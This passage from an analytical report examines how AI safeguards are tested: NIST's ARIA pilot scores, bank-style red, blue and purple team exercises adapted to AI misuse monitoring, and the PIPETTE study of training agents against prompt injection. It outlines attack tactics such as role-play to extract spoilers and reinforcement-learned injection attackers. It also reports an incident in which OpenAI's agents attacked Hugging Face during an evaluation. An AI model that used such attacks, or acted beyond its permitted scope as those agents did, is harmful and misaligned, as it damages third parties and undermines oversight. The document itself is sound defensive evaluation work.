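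Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot, according to NIST (2025). Four of them answered questions about risk, including whether the application had violated its guardrail. Of their 964 answers to that question, 185 were "yes", 445 were "no" and 111 were "unable to determine". The other 223 recorded no decision because of the annotator's answer to an earlier question. The violation rate among the "yes" and "no" answers was 29%.

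In a second set of answers, which NIST calls calibrated, 18% (49 of 267) were "yes". The two sets may cover different dialogues, so calibration may not explain the drop. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the applications fail in regular use, because the dialogues include attacks and scripted tests.

The testers also filled in questionnaires. Red teamers stated how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the successful ones had taken. Field testers rated the application's helpfulness and accuracy, among other qualities, and said whether it had revealed spoilers. They also said whether they were likely to watch the show, which a company can't learn from its chat logs.

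### From answers to a score

NIST combined these inputs in a measurement tree, a method that *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) sets out formally. The individual answers are at the bottom of the tree, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher numbers mean more risk. Each point above them summarises the points directly below, and the top holds a single score. A reader can trace that score back to the answers that produced it.

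Greenberg and colleagues published trees for three applications, based on 196 annotated sessions and on ratings from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. The TV application's scores were:

| | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Testers' own ratings | None | 3.34 | 5.00 |
| Combined | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |

Each combined score is the average of the two scores above it. The application's overall score is the highest of the three, 4.29, which Greenberg and colleagues interpret as potentially moderate risk. Based on these scores, regular use seems riskier than an attack.

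That result depends on how NIST summarised the field testers' ratings on the five questions used in the tree. Helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction each scored 5.00, which corresponds to the middle of the questionnaire's seven-point scale. Accuracy scored 1.67, and the question about spoilers scored 0. NIST used the median of these five scores, 5.00, rather than the mean, 3.33. With the mean, the field-testing score would fall to 3.46, just below the red-teaming score, and the overall score would fall to 3.55. A median is reasonable with so few testers because one unusual answer can't move it far, but here the choice determines whether attacks or regular use get the worse score.

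The 4.29 also has little to do with spoilers. It is high mainly because the field testers were lukewarm about the application's usefulness. The annotators' question about guardrail violations is one of seven that make up half of the field-testing score, so it accounts for a fourteenth of that score, the same as their question about superfluous information. This weighting is reasonable because NIST built the tree to measure validity and reliability, meaning how dependably an application does its intended job. But the guardrail question on its own is a better measure of the safeguard.

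People also have to use judgement when they choose the questions, decide what number to assign to an answer of "unable to determine", and group the questions into branches. In the pilot, NIST matched the questions to what it wanted to measure only after the testing, so the results could have influenced its choices, even unintentionally. In future, NIST plans to do this matching while it designs the questions.

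Using the highest of the three top-level scores as the overall score is cautious, because a good result in one kind of test can't offset a bad one in another. It also gives a lot of influence to whichever test had the least data. The meal-planning application's overall score of 6.30 came entirely from model testing, while it scored 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. The model-testing script had eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, one of which asked for them "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores came from small samples. They suggest that the application may handle scripted prompts badly, that the script may not resemble real meal planning, or that users may have missed problems the annotators noticed.

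On the field-testing question about superfluous information, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. Such close agreement is surprising because they used different models for different tasks, and it suggests a problem with the data. The whole pilot produced only 65 annotations in the category that includes this question, and the calculation may have filled the gaps with a common value.

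### Guardrail violations under attack and in regular use

The guardrail question allows a fairer comparison than the combined scores, which use different questionnaires for red teamers and field testers. Annotators labelled dialogues from all three kinds of test in the same way so that differences would show up, as Schwartz, Waters and colleagues explain in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (2024). The guardrail scores were:

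| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| TV Spoilers | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal Planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

All three applications scored lower in field testing than in red teaming, as one would expect if safeguards fail less often in regular use than under attack. The gap was large for two applications and small for Pathfinder.

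The TV application's scores of 54% for attacks and 33% for ordinary conversations aren't the rates at which it violated its guardrail. NIST doesn't divide its counts of violations between red teaming and field testing, and it gives no margins of error for the scores. The pilot therefore provides no estimate of how much more often the guardrails failed under attack. NIST also warns against comparing the applications, since each had a different task.

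Annotators and field testers seem to have disagreed about the TV application. The testers' median score for revealed spoilers was 0, meaning that the typical tester strongly disagreed that the application had revealed any, but the annotators' guardrail score for the same kind of test was 3.26. Both scores could be right. The annotators also counted permitted information that the application withheld, and the median can be 0 even if a few testers did see spoilers. The testers may also have missed some spoilers, because somebody who hasn't watched a series can't always tell that a detail gives away the ending.

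There were so few testers that, even if all 19 had used the TV application and none had seen a spoiler, the share of users who would see one could still be as high as 15%.

These weaknesses matter less because NIST presented the pilot as a way to develop measurement methods, not to judge the applications. The plan calls for far fewer tests and testers than a full evaluation and forbids participants to advertise their results. The method worked in the sense that NIST collected comparable annotations from scripts, attacks and ordinary use.

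### Do flaws found by attack appear in regular use?

*Reality Check*, a May 2025 position paper by Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, argues for combining red teaming with field testing because conventional tests examine what a system produces but seldom what happens when people use it. Red teaming can identify failures, and field testing can then measure how common they are in regular use. Field testing may also reveal failures that no attacker found, because they arise only when people ask ordinary questions repeatedly.

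Suppose a red team finds two ways to get spoilers out of a TV application. One is a long role-play in which the application pretends to be the show's writer. The other is to ask what an actor did next, since the answer may reveal that the actor's character dies. In an invented field test with 1,000 people, nobody tries the role-play, but 200 ask about an actor and 30 of them get a spoiler. The red team's report would list both attacks as successful. From the field test, the developer also learns that the second flaw affects about 3% of users, and should probably fix it first.

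This reasoning is persuasive for failures that people don't want, such as spoilers or a recipe with nuts for somebody who is allergic to them, but much weaker for misuse. The TV scenario also tests whether a model withholds information, but its field testers want the guardrail to hold, while a person looking for dangerous biological information wants it to fail. If no field tester finds the role-play, a determined misuser still might. The red team is a better stand-in for that person, and field testing is more useful for finding out how often the safeguard withholds information that people are entitled to.

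A field test of this size is also too small to measure rare failures, such as those OpenAI forecast from over a million ordinary conversations. But outsiders can run a field test before release and without access to a company's private conversations. They can also ask participants afterwards whether they believed an answer and what they would do with it.

Schwartz and colleagues want field tests with hundreds or even thousands of people, who return over days or weeks so that evaluators can see how their behaviour changes. They also call for random assignment and for blinding, which keeps people unaware of details that could bias their behaviour. They accept that such work has a reputation for being slower and more expensive than benchmarks. The pilot was far smaller. Under its rules, evaluators had to be able to reset each application to the same starting state for a new session, and the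 plan left the study of users over longer periods to future evaluations.

*Reality Check* doesn't report an experiment, and it isn't independent support for ARIA because its lead author also led the pilot's evaluation plan and several other people worked on both. The pilot's guardrail scores are consistent with the paper's claim that attacks and regular use give different results, but they are too uncertain to show which flaws found by attackers also affected ordinary users. To find out, evaluators would have to record each successful attack and look for the same failure in the field-test dialogues.

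### ARIA in 2026

ARIA has continued, though apparently without a second round of tests. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) still listed the programme and described its purpose as providing resources for organisations to evaluate their own systems. In September, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. As of June, the programme's resource page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, listed only material for ARIA 0.1. The 2024 plan anticipated a full evaluation with many more field testers, but NIST does not appear to have published results from one.

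## Blue and purple teams for AI safeguards

In ARIA, annotators found guardrail violations in dialogues that NIST had given them to label. A company's own analysts have a harder job, because they must notice a few harmful conversations among a great many ordinary ones, without knowing when the next one will come. Large European banks already have to test their security staff under similar conditions.

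### How banks test their defenders

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a framework for such tests, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming), in May 2018 and updated it in January 2025. A red team imitates likely attackers of a particular bank, and its targets are critical systems in live use, according to an ECB supervisory guide (2025). The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law adopted in 2022, requires banks that the EU classes as significant to undergo such a test at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

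Inside the bank, only a control team knows about the test. It manages the risks and decides what to do when something unexpected happens. A test manager advises the control team and can declare the test invalid. The blue team doesn't know about the test, so it should treat whatever it notices as a real attack.

The attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks, and keeping it secret can be difficult. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes several ways the test can go wrong. Security staff who suspect a test may stray from their normal procedures, which makes the result less realistic. Staff who think the attack is real may shut down an important system or call the police. Sometimes the control team can offer a cover story, such as a routine local security test, and continue the exercise.

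After the attack phase, the blue team learns what happened. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), it receives at least a draft of the red team's report before writing its own. The two teams then hold a replay, in which they go back through the attack together. For example, if a red-team member says they entered a server on a Tuesday night, an analyst can check whether an alarm went off and who saw it.

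A purple-teaming exercise follows the replay, no later than ten weeks after the attack phase ends. The teams choose its topics together. They can examine weaknesses that the attack exposed and steps that the red team could have taken but didn't, and work out how the blue team might have responded. The ECB made the exercise mandatory in the 2025 update to match the technical standards under DORA, which are in the European Commission's regulation on testing.

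A bank can also bring the teams together during the attack phase, but only if the control team has suspended the test and has no other way to continue it, and the test manager agrees. In one version, which the ECB calls "catch-and-release", the blue team learns about the test and reports whatever it detects to the red team over a private channel. If the red team confirms that the activity was its own, the blue team releases the account or machine it has locked, and the test goes on.

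### What carries over to AI

Keeping the test secret is as useful for an AI company as for a bank. The company also has to hide it from the engineers who tune its filters, because they could lower a threshold while it runs. Catch-and-release resembles the way the UK safety case handles bans, where testers are told of a ban but keep their accounts.

A bank's blue team looks for an intruder who moves through a network for weeks and leaves traces that, once found, are hard to explain innocently. But an AI company may have hundreds of unrelated people misusing its AI, and a conversation can remain ambiguous even to someone who reads all of it. An exercise for AI safeguards therefore needs many separate test cases and a count of false alarms. Many cases also let the company estimate a detection rate, which it couldn't do from a single long attack.

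The test cases also have to be safe. The control team needs requests that the company's rules forbid but whose answers would do little damage, and trusted testers who delete the answers they receive. NIST's harmless stand-ins, such as requests for television spoilers, won't work here because a filter trained to recognise requests for malware won't flag them.

### Measuring the blue team

Four measures cover most of what a company needs to know about its analysts' work:

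- Detection share = planted cases that an analyst recognises as misuse / planted cases that get past the automatic safeguards
- Time to detect = time from the first harmful answer to the analyst's recognition
- Time to respond = time from recognition to the action that stops the misuse
- False alarms per analyst = harmless conversations sent for review each day / analysts on duty

Detection time has to be counted from the harmful answer. If it were counted from the first alert, a case that went unflagged for a week could still count as detected within minutes. The last measure is the analysts' workload, which a false alarm rate doesn't capture. If traffic doubles and the false alarm rate stays the same, each analyst has twice as many harmless conversations to read.

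In a report on managing AI's cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers track how accurate their detection systems are, how complex attacks are becoming and how often interventions succeed. None of these measures how quickly developers intervene, which matters because a ban achieves little once the user has all the answers.

An incident in July 2026 shows how long detection can take. AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. This was nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, so even an instant response could not have interrupted it.

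The nine days measure the time to attribution, and somebody at OpenAI may have seen a warning sign earlier. The agents were also taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so the delay is poor evidence of how quickly OpenAI would notice misuse by a customer. A company could measure such a delay without waiting for an incident by having one of its agents break its instructions by contacting a decoy server that the company owns, and timing how long it takes for anyone to notice.

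### An exercise step by step

An exercise for a chatbot could go as follows:

1. A small control team chooses the kinds of misuse to test, decides when to stop the exercise and arranges to intercept any report to the police about a planted case.
2. The red team prepares the cases. Each is an account that makes a series of requests. Some should be as simple as the claims of permission that Cisco Talos observed. The control team records in advance which safeguards ought to react.
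3. Over several weeks, testers send the cases through the same apps that customers use, at irregular times and in small numbers. The analysts don't know.
4. For each case, the control team records what every safeguard did and when, from the model's refusal to the closing of the account.
5. The control team tells the blue team about the exercise. Both teams go through the missed cases and agree on where each one got past.
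6. The company makes repairs. The red team then sends new cases, and the company counts false alarms on harmless traffic again.

All the figures in the following example are invented. A company has six analysts, and its monitoring software sends them 300 conversations a day. Over 20 working days, the red team plants 60 cases, and the control team follows each for at least a week. The model's refusals and the filters stop 24 of them completely. The other 36 produce at least one harmful answer:

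| What happened next | Cases | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst recognised the misuse | 15 | None needed for detection |
| An analyst read the conversation and judged it harmless | 4 | Show analysts more of the account's history |
| The conversation was still waiting for an analyst at the end | 3 | Sort the queue by severity, or hire more staff |
| The software gave it too low a score to flag | 8 | Retrain the software on similar conversations |
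| The software never received it | 6 | Connect the app that the software had missed |

The detection share is 15 out of 36, or 42%, with a 95% range from about 27% to 58%. The software flagged 22 of the 30 conversations it received, so a laboratory test of the software alone might have shown a success rate of about 73%. The gap comes from the analysts' decisions, the queue, and the six conversations that never reached the software. Those six are like the checks in Wu's assistant that recorded a pass without running. A planted case can reveal such a fault because the control team knows there should have been an alert.

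The median time to detect was nine hours for the 15 detected cases. This figure is misleading on its own because it leaves out the 21 cases that nobody detected. Fewer than half of the 36 cases were detected, so the median for all of them is longer than the week for which the control team followed them. The median time to respond was five hours. In four of the 15 detected cases, the tester already had every answer when the company closed the account.

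Of the 300 conversations that analysts receive each day, 288 are harmless. Each analyst gets 48 of these false alarms and spends four hours on them, at five minutes each. The company could lower the software's threshold to catch the eight cases that scored too low. If that doubled the false alarms, each analyst would need eight hours a day to read them, and many more real cases would be left waiting.

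It helps to have both teams present at this point. The red team can explain what the eight cases have in common, so that the engineers can retrain the software to recognise it without lowering the threshold for everything. The blue team can say how many more alerts it could handle.

After the repairs, the company reruns the 21 missed cases to check that each repair works. It then needs to test the blue team on cases the team hasn't seen. Suppose 40 new cases get past the automatic safeguards, half of them similar to those in the review and half of kinds the review didn't cover. Analysts detect 16 of the 20 familiar cases and 9 of the 20 unfamiliar ones. The overall detection rate rises from 42% to 63%, with almost all of the improvement coming from the familiar kinds. The blue team detects 45% of the unfamiliar cases, which is about the same as its rate before the repairs.

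In the retest on harmless traffic, false alarms rise from 48 to 60 per analyst a day, which adds an hour of reading for each of the six analysts. The company can now weigh those six hours of staff time a day against better detection of the kinds of misuse it already knows about.

### Who does which job

*Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, 2021), published before ChatGPT's release, proposed organising AI developers into coloured teams, a scheme adapted from cybersecurity. A yellow team builds the model, a red team attacks it and a blue team works out defences. Three mixed teams pass on what these teams learn. The orange team teaches the builders about attacks, the green team builds the defences into new models, and the purple team turns successful attacks into defences and keeps a standard set of attacks for testing.

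Under the scheme, when developers can't stop an attack without making the model perform too badly, they pass it to a review board as a known risk. This is sensible, because somebody then has to decide whether to accept the risk. Kalin and colleagues also expect people to belong to more than one team, so the six colours don't require six separate groups of people.

The paper doesn't report a trial of the scheme. Its blue team mostly advises on design, such as the choice of data and model architecture. Kalin and colleagues also want developers to look for attacks on the live model, but they include this under maintenance and don't assign it to any team. Most of the failures in the invented exercise occurred in this kind of daily work.

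Interviews suggest that the division between teams is often less clear in practice. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming generative AI. In several organisations, the same people or units did both red-team and blue-team work. One participant described a day of researching new threats, simulating attacks and then reporting recommended improvements. Ren and colleagues attribute the overlap to limited resources, pressure to work efficiently and the need for constant adaptation.

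Combining the roles can help a company fix flaws sooner after finding them. But people who write the test cases know about them in advance, so a company with a combined team would need somebody else to plant them. Otherwise it could still hold the joint review, but its detection share and detection times would be poor measures of how well the team detects cases it doesn't already know about.

Managers can also distort a test. One participant, who did red-teaming for an outside firm, recalled that furious leaders had ordered the team to halt its attacks, and said, "They want the blue team to win." Seventeen interviews, mostly with people who had less than a year's experience, can't show how common this is. But even the possibility is a reason to copy the banks' test manager, who can invalidate a test that breaks the rules. An AI company could give that power to an outside evaluator, who has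 less to lose from a bad result.

### Stronger attacks and better defences

A purple team should help the defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a red team with more successful attacks helps more, using prompt injection attacks on AI agents. Each red team was a language model that learned by trial and error to write attacks. The researchers then trained the agent to resist the attacks that had worked.

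He et al. began with two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. Against an agent built on Llama-8B, PISmith led by only two percentage points. They trained each agent on each attacker's successful attacks in two ways. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker's hidden instructions. In supervised training, they taught the agent to copy what it had done when there was no attack.

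They then tried three other attacks on 40 new tasks. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best, so lower figures mean a better defence. The last column is for a third attacker, which He and colleagues designed.

| Agent and training | Trained on RL-Hammer | Trained on PISmith | Trained on PIPETTE's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
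| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith was the stronger attacker on both models, but training on its attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 points, so the gap in the first row is eight tasks and the other gaps are only one or two. The results are good evidence that training on more successful attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

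He and colleagues suspect that both attackers kept rewording a few strategies. An agent trained on thousands of versions of the same trick may learn to resist only that trick. Their attacker therefore gets an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy not covered by its growing catalogue of known ones. This attacker had the highest success rate in training on both models, 71% and 41%, and produced the best defence in every row. Strong attacks can therefore also be useful for training a defence, provided they are varied enough.

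He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown lack of variety to be the only cause. The new attacker also collected more successful attacks than the others, which may also have contributed. They used a language model to judge how well the catalogue explained an attack, and haven't checked its judgements against people's.

The study also supports retesting on harmless work. The Llama agent completed 40% of 97 ordinary tasks before any training, but only 15% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks. A team that retested only with attacks would have missed this drop. After training with the full PIPETTE method, which gives the agent feedback on individual pieces of its output as well as on the final result, it completed 41%.

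He and colleagues also tested the finished defence against attackers that could revise their attempts around 250 times per task. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the defence cut the success rate of the stronger of two such attacks from 92.5% to 10%. The attackers used small language models, and the researchers expect a larger effort might succeed more often. They also ran only one round of attack and training, which can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the repaired agent.

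The "blue" part of PIPETTE is training, with no analysts or alerts, so the study can't show whether varied attacks would improve human detection. It does suggest counting test cases by strategy. If the 60 planted cases in the invented exercise all relied on three strategies, they would be closer to three tests than to 60, and the range of 27% to 58% around the detection share would be much too narrow.

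### Objections

Analysts might learn to recognise planted cases, because a red-team member has no real plan to hurt anyone and may use a new account with no history. The control team can check for this afterwards by asking analysts which conversations they suspected were tests. If analysts suspected planted cases no more often than real misuse, the tests probably stayed secret. Analysts can know that tests happen from time to time, as staff at a large bank must, as long as they don't know when.

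Even well-disguised cases may differ from real misuse. The red team can copy cases that the company has confirmed in the past, but the company caught all of those, so the detection share would probably be too high. Like an attack success rate, the share also depends on which cases the testers chose. But the control team knows about every planted case, including those that nobody noticed, which is an advantage over counting cases in ordinary traffic.

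The exercise also takes some of the analysts' time away from real misuse. In the invented example, the 22 flagged cases made up 0.4% of the analysts' queue over four weeks, and a first reading of them all would take less than two hours at five minutes each. In a real emergency, the control team could end the exercise or postpone the rest, as the ECB allows when a real cyberattack coincides with a bank's test.

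Privacy is a more serious problem, because tracing a conversation through every safeguard requires detailed records. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) acknowledges that human review can expose users' messages to strangers, and that many users may not want a company to keep their conversations. But the planted conversations belong to the company, so both teams can trace and replay them without reading anything a customer wrote.

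The harmless traffic comes from customers, and someone has to read it to decide which alerts are false, though not to count them. A company can limit this intrusion by labelling only conversations that its analysts would have reviewed anyway. The Forum suggests that access controls without detailed monitoring may be more appropriate for users with sensitive or classified material. Planted cases could still test the refusals and filters for these users, but there would be no monitoring to test.

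Repeated exercises can also inflate the results. After each joint review, the blue team knows more about how the red team works, so its next score may rise even if it is no better at detecting misuse by other people. One participant interviewed by Ren and colleagues worked on a team that discussed only an assigned list of keywords, so its test was narrow from the start. A study by He and colleagues reduced the problem of familiarity by training an agent on one collection of tasks and testing it on another, with attacks it hadn't encountered. A company could bring in a different red team for the retest, or leave some kinds of misuse out of the review so that they stay unfamiliar. But it needs to repair a dangerous flaw immediately, even if that uses up a good test case.

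No AI developer appears to have published a complete exercise of this kind, from planted cases to a retest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* mentions that developers "may" run exercises between red and blue teams, but cites no completed one. The Forum's report on cyber risks recommends red-teaming and continued monitoring as separate activities. Companies may have run joint exercises privately, but outsiders don't know what share of planted misuse their analysts detected or how long it took them.
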